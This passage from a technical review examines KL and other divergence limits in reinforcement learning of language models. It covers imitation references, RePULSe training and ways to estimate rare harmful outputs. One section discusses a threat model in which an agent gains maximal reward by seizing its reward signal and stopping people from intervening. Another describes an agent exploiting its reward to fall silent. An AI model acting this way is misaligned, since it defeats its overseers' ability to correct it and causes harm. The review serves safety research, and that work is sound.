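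A ratio cap would restrain such a policy better. If the imitator gives the high-reward behaviour a probability of one in a million per lifetime, a KL limit of 14 nats lets the agent adopt it in every lifetime, while a ratio cap of 100 allows it in at most one lifetime in 10,000. But a cap of 100 over an agent's whole lifetime would also leave it very little room to improve.

The bound does not depend on the amount of training data. More data only makes more events familiar, so the remaining new ones take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of step number 10ⁿ is always new, and describing it takes little more than the digits of n. Going from a million steps to a trillion changes n from 6 to 12, which adds about one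 bit, or 0.7 nats. A developer therefore can't relax the KL limit much because the imitator has seen more data. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen and colleagues prove that a high-reward policy can fit within the limit. To conclude that this is dangerous, they also assume that the reward is imperfect and that nearly maximal reward is a bad sign. In their main example, the agent can secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of its reward signal and stopping people from intervening. The agent must be able to find such a strategy and to wait for a new event. The limit must also cover the agent's whole life as one sequence, without resets.

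Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small because it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But a budget of 20 nats corresponds to 29 bits, or fewer than four characters of text, and no program that plans ahead is that short in an ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a total budget of 20 nats is unsafe. It is more worrying for budgets that grow with length. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10,000 nats over a million tokens, or about 1,800 characters, which is enough for a short program.

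A trained neural network is also not a Solomonoff inductor. Some researchers suspect that networks generalise well because they too favour short programs. Cohen and colleagues do not assume this, so they tested the idea on a real model.

### How far the silent teacher was from people

The test was the experiment described earlier, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing. Mixtral-8x7B was the imitator. For each token, the agent's network chose how much of its remaining KL budget to use and proposed a new distribution. The code then mixed this distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that used up the chosen amount. The budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats.

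The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and judged Mixtral's better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%. It also judged Mixtral's more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents' in 96% of cases. More optimisation within a larger budget thus made the teacher perform worse and behave more simply.

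Cohen and colleagues rely on a plausibility argument, rather than a measurement, to judge how far the agents had moved from people. If an agent always behaves in a certain way and stays within 10 nats of a reference, the reference must behave that way in at least one in 22,026 conversations. They doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from people, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

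But that calculation assumes the agent is always silent, and the 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time. An agent that fell silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats of human behaviour even if people fell silent in only 5 of every 10 billion. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a predictive model assigns some probability to simple, unlikely behaviour and that reward training can find it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether high-reward policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple regardless of its reward.

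### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a more cautious imitator as the reference. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one that keeps a set of credible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

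Suppose one credible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

If the set contains a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Every density ratio against the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio against the demonstrator, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. The same is true of χ² limits and ratio caps. In the two-outcome example, the demonstrator never takes the action, so the imitator never takes it either, and any finite KL limit keeps the action's probability at zero.

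The 2022 paper tested the imitator on a toy problem with 531,441 possible demonstrators. The imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

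The proven guarantees are much weaker than this result. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the starting weight of the correct model, that model stays in the set forever. The cubed probabilities of asking also have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer. But with the toy problem's settings and equal starting weights, the proven limit on that sum is about 10⁵⁰, which is too large to restrict requests in a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantees also require a correct model to be among the candidates and α to be well below w, which nobody knows. Lowering α makes the set more likely to contain the correct model, but it also keeps more models in the set, so they disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

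Nobody has tried this kind of reference with a language model, because there is no known practical way to approximate it. The method requires a weight for every plausible account of how the demonstrator behaves, but ordinary training produces only one network. Several separately trained networks could stand in for these accounts. PEPO, the preference method discussed earlier, also uses the lowest probability among several policies, although it doesn't include requests for help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Even if the method worked, an agent that stays close to what trusted people might do could not go far beyond human ability.

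### Undesired outputs that the reference already produces

If the reference policy sometimes produces an undesired output and rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β still gives that output at least exp(−R/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Under a pure χ² penalty, the optimal policy can assign it zero probability.

People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). An output that occurs once in a million responses will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. The table shows how many occurrences to expect in a billion responses from the optimal policy when β is 0.1 and all other responses have equal rewards. The χ² penalty is (β/2) × χ², as before.

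| Reward of the undesired output, relative to other responses | Reverse KL penalty | χ² penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0.045 | 0 | 91 |
| 0.2 lower | 135 | 0 | 333 |
| 0.05 lower | 607 | 500 | 667 |
| The same | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 higher | 7,389 | 3,000 | 500 million |

If the reward for the bad output is clearly lower than for the others, the minimum under reverse KL hardly matters, because it is only 0.045 occurrences per billion, or one in 22 billion. The penalties differ most when the reward is only slightly lower. If the reward is no lower, every penalty leaves the output as common as it was. This is likely for an output too rare to appear in the reward model's training data.

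Removing a one-in-a-million output requires only a millionth of a nat of reverse KL and a χ² of about one in a million, so a limit on either divergence does not prevent it. Only a forward KL limit rules out complete removal. Even without a forward KL limit, removal is difficult because it improves the average reward by at most a millionth, which is far too little to notice among the random variation in training.

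Ordinary training also directly lowers an output's probability only when it samples that output, so progress slows as the output becomes rarer. Suppose a policy chooses between one good and one bad response, and training follows the exact gradient of average reward with no penalty. Once the probability q of the bad response is small, 1/q grows at a roughly constant rate, so each further tenfold reduction in q takes about ten times as much training as the one before.

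### Searching for bad outputs in order to suppress them

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, introduced a method called RePULSe that seeks out these outputs during training. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to produce outputs that are fairly likely under the current policy but have low rewards. The proposal's target gives each output y a probability proportional to

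π(y) · exp(−k · r(y))

where π is the current policy and a larger k puts more emphasis on low rewards. This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the reward reversed and the current policy as the reference.

At each step, RePULSe samples from the proposal and reweights the samples to better match the target. It then lowers the policy's log-probability of those outputs while ordinary reinforcement learning continues. Because the target changes with the current policy, the search moves on to whichever bad outputs are still likely. The researchers trained the proposal with forward KL so that it would cover many kinds of bad output instead of concentrating on one.

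The researchers first tested the method on DistilGPT2, a very small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and answers of two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The answers were short enough for them to calculate the exact probability of producing any word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and RLOO, the two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

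Two larger tests used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Typical reward range | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward below which an output counted as bad | −5 | −7 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.2 | 2 |

The researchers compared RePULSe with PPO, RLOO and a version of RLOO with a reward transformed to penalize low scores more heavily. Another baseline kept RePULSe's extra loss but drew its samples from the policy instead of a trained proposal. RePULSe uses two sets of samples per step, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates.

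The researchers plotted each method's bad-output rate against its average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. In the second test, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the baselines. In the first, it did so only where the rate of bad outputs was low. RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack. On ten prompts, the researchers searched automatically for a suffix that would provoke a bad output. The attack succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, although in the second test this required a heavy weight on the extra loss.

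RePULSe can push an output's probability below the minimum that the KL penalty alone would set, because the extra loss changes the objective's optimum. In the second test, with that penalty alone, an output scoring −10 could become at most about 22,000 times less likely. Reducing its probability further lowers the average return only slightly, because the output is already rare.

However, the evaluation can't confirm that the method works on one-in-a-million failures. In the first test, each of ten runs produced 50,000 responses for evaluation. An output with a one-in-a-million chance per response would have only a 39% chance of appearing at least once among those 500,000 responses. The evaluation also used the reward model to define bad outputs, so the results don't cover failures that the reward model fails to detect.

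The advantage in the larger tests also depended on a strong KL penalty, under which ordinary training had nearly finished improving. With weaker penalties, RePULSe still outperformed baselines that made the same number of passes through the data, but it fell well short of baselines that made twice as many passes and used about the same number of samples as RePULSe. The researchers expect RePULSe to overtake them with much longer training, but they have not tested this. They also warn that the proposal model is in a sense trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do damage if somebody stole or released it.

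### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

To know how much a divergence limit protects against an unwanted output, a developer needs to know how often the reference policy produces it. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about three million responses, none containing that output, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models that always choose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output: searching for inputs that trigger it, and extrapolating from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching did best. They also argue that a training method could minimise the estimated probability directly,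 which would generalise adversarial training.

Angell and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and studied the randomness in the response, which is the setting of the divergence limits in most of the preceding analysis. They asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of questions that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Single answer, most probable token each time | 10,000 random samples |
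|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

They used importance sampling to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They made an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards harmful answers. They then sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate.

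Suppose that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the unsafe version does so one time in five, and that the different harmful answers occur in the same proportions in both. Each harmful answer sampled from the unsafe version then has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 such samples are harmful, so the estimate of the original model's harmful-answer rate has a relative standard error of about 9%. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

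The squared relative error of the estimate is χ²/n, where n is the number of samples and χ² measures how far the original model's harmful answers are from the unsafe model's output. The method therefore depends on coverage in the same way as best-of-N sampling. In the example, it needs about 2,500 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Real steered models reproduce the harmful answers less faithfully, and in measurements the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

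Poor coverage can also skew the estimate without any warning. If the unsafe model almost never gives one kind of harmful answer, the samples will probably contain none of that kind, and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which can't confirm rates far below one in 10,000. They also note that the automated judge that decides what is harmful can be wrong.

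Other methods avoid a separate unsafe model. In principle, a sampler could favour partial responses according to their chance of ending in failure. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this chance, before the first token, is exactly the probability the developer wants to estimate, so practical methods need a substitute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from the model's internal representations to periodically move the sampling budget towards the partial responses that look most likely to fail, while still drawing all samples from the original model.

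*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into stages. If one case in ten passes each of six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million, though no single stage is rare. At every stage, the method discards the cases that fail and makes varied copies of those that pass. In models of one to four layers, it estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Searching for real inputs often found none that triggered the rarest outputs, so it gave an estimate of zero. The best earlier method tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm.

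The effect of underestimating a reference probability also depends on which divergence a developer limits. If the true reference probability is ten times the estimate, the highest probability possible after training is ten times what the developer expected under a ratio cap, and about three times under a χ² limit. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, it rises only from 0.095 to 0.118 if the estimate was one in a million, but that is because the limit already allowed an increase from one in a million to 0.095.

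A developer must also account for prompts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. Let p be the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour being tested for. The paper reports that −ln p for the riskiest prompts shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000, the forecast p for the riskiest prompt is about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among 100,000.

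Tests of this forecasting method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. Most of the tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging whole answers. The method also assumes the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts.

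Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to craft an attack. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewording. If Phi-4 were the reference policy, a ratio cap of 10 would limit the chance of a harmful answer to about one in 100,000 for the original wording but would place no limit on it for the riskiest rewording.
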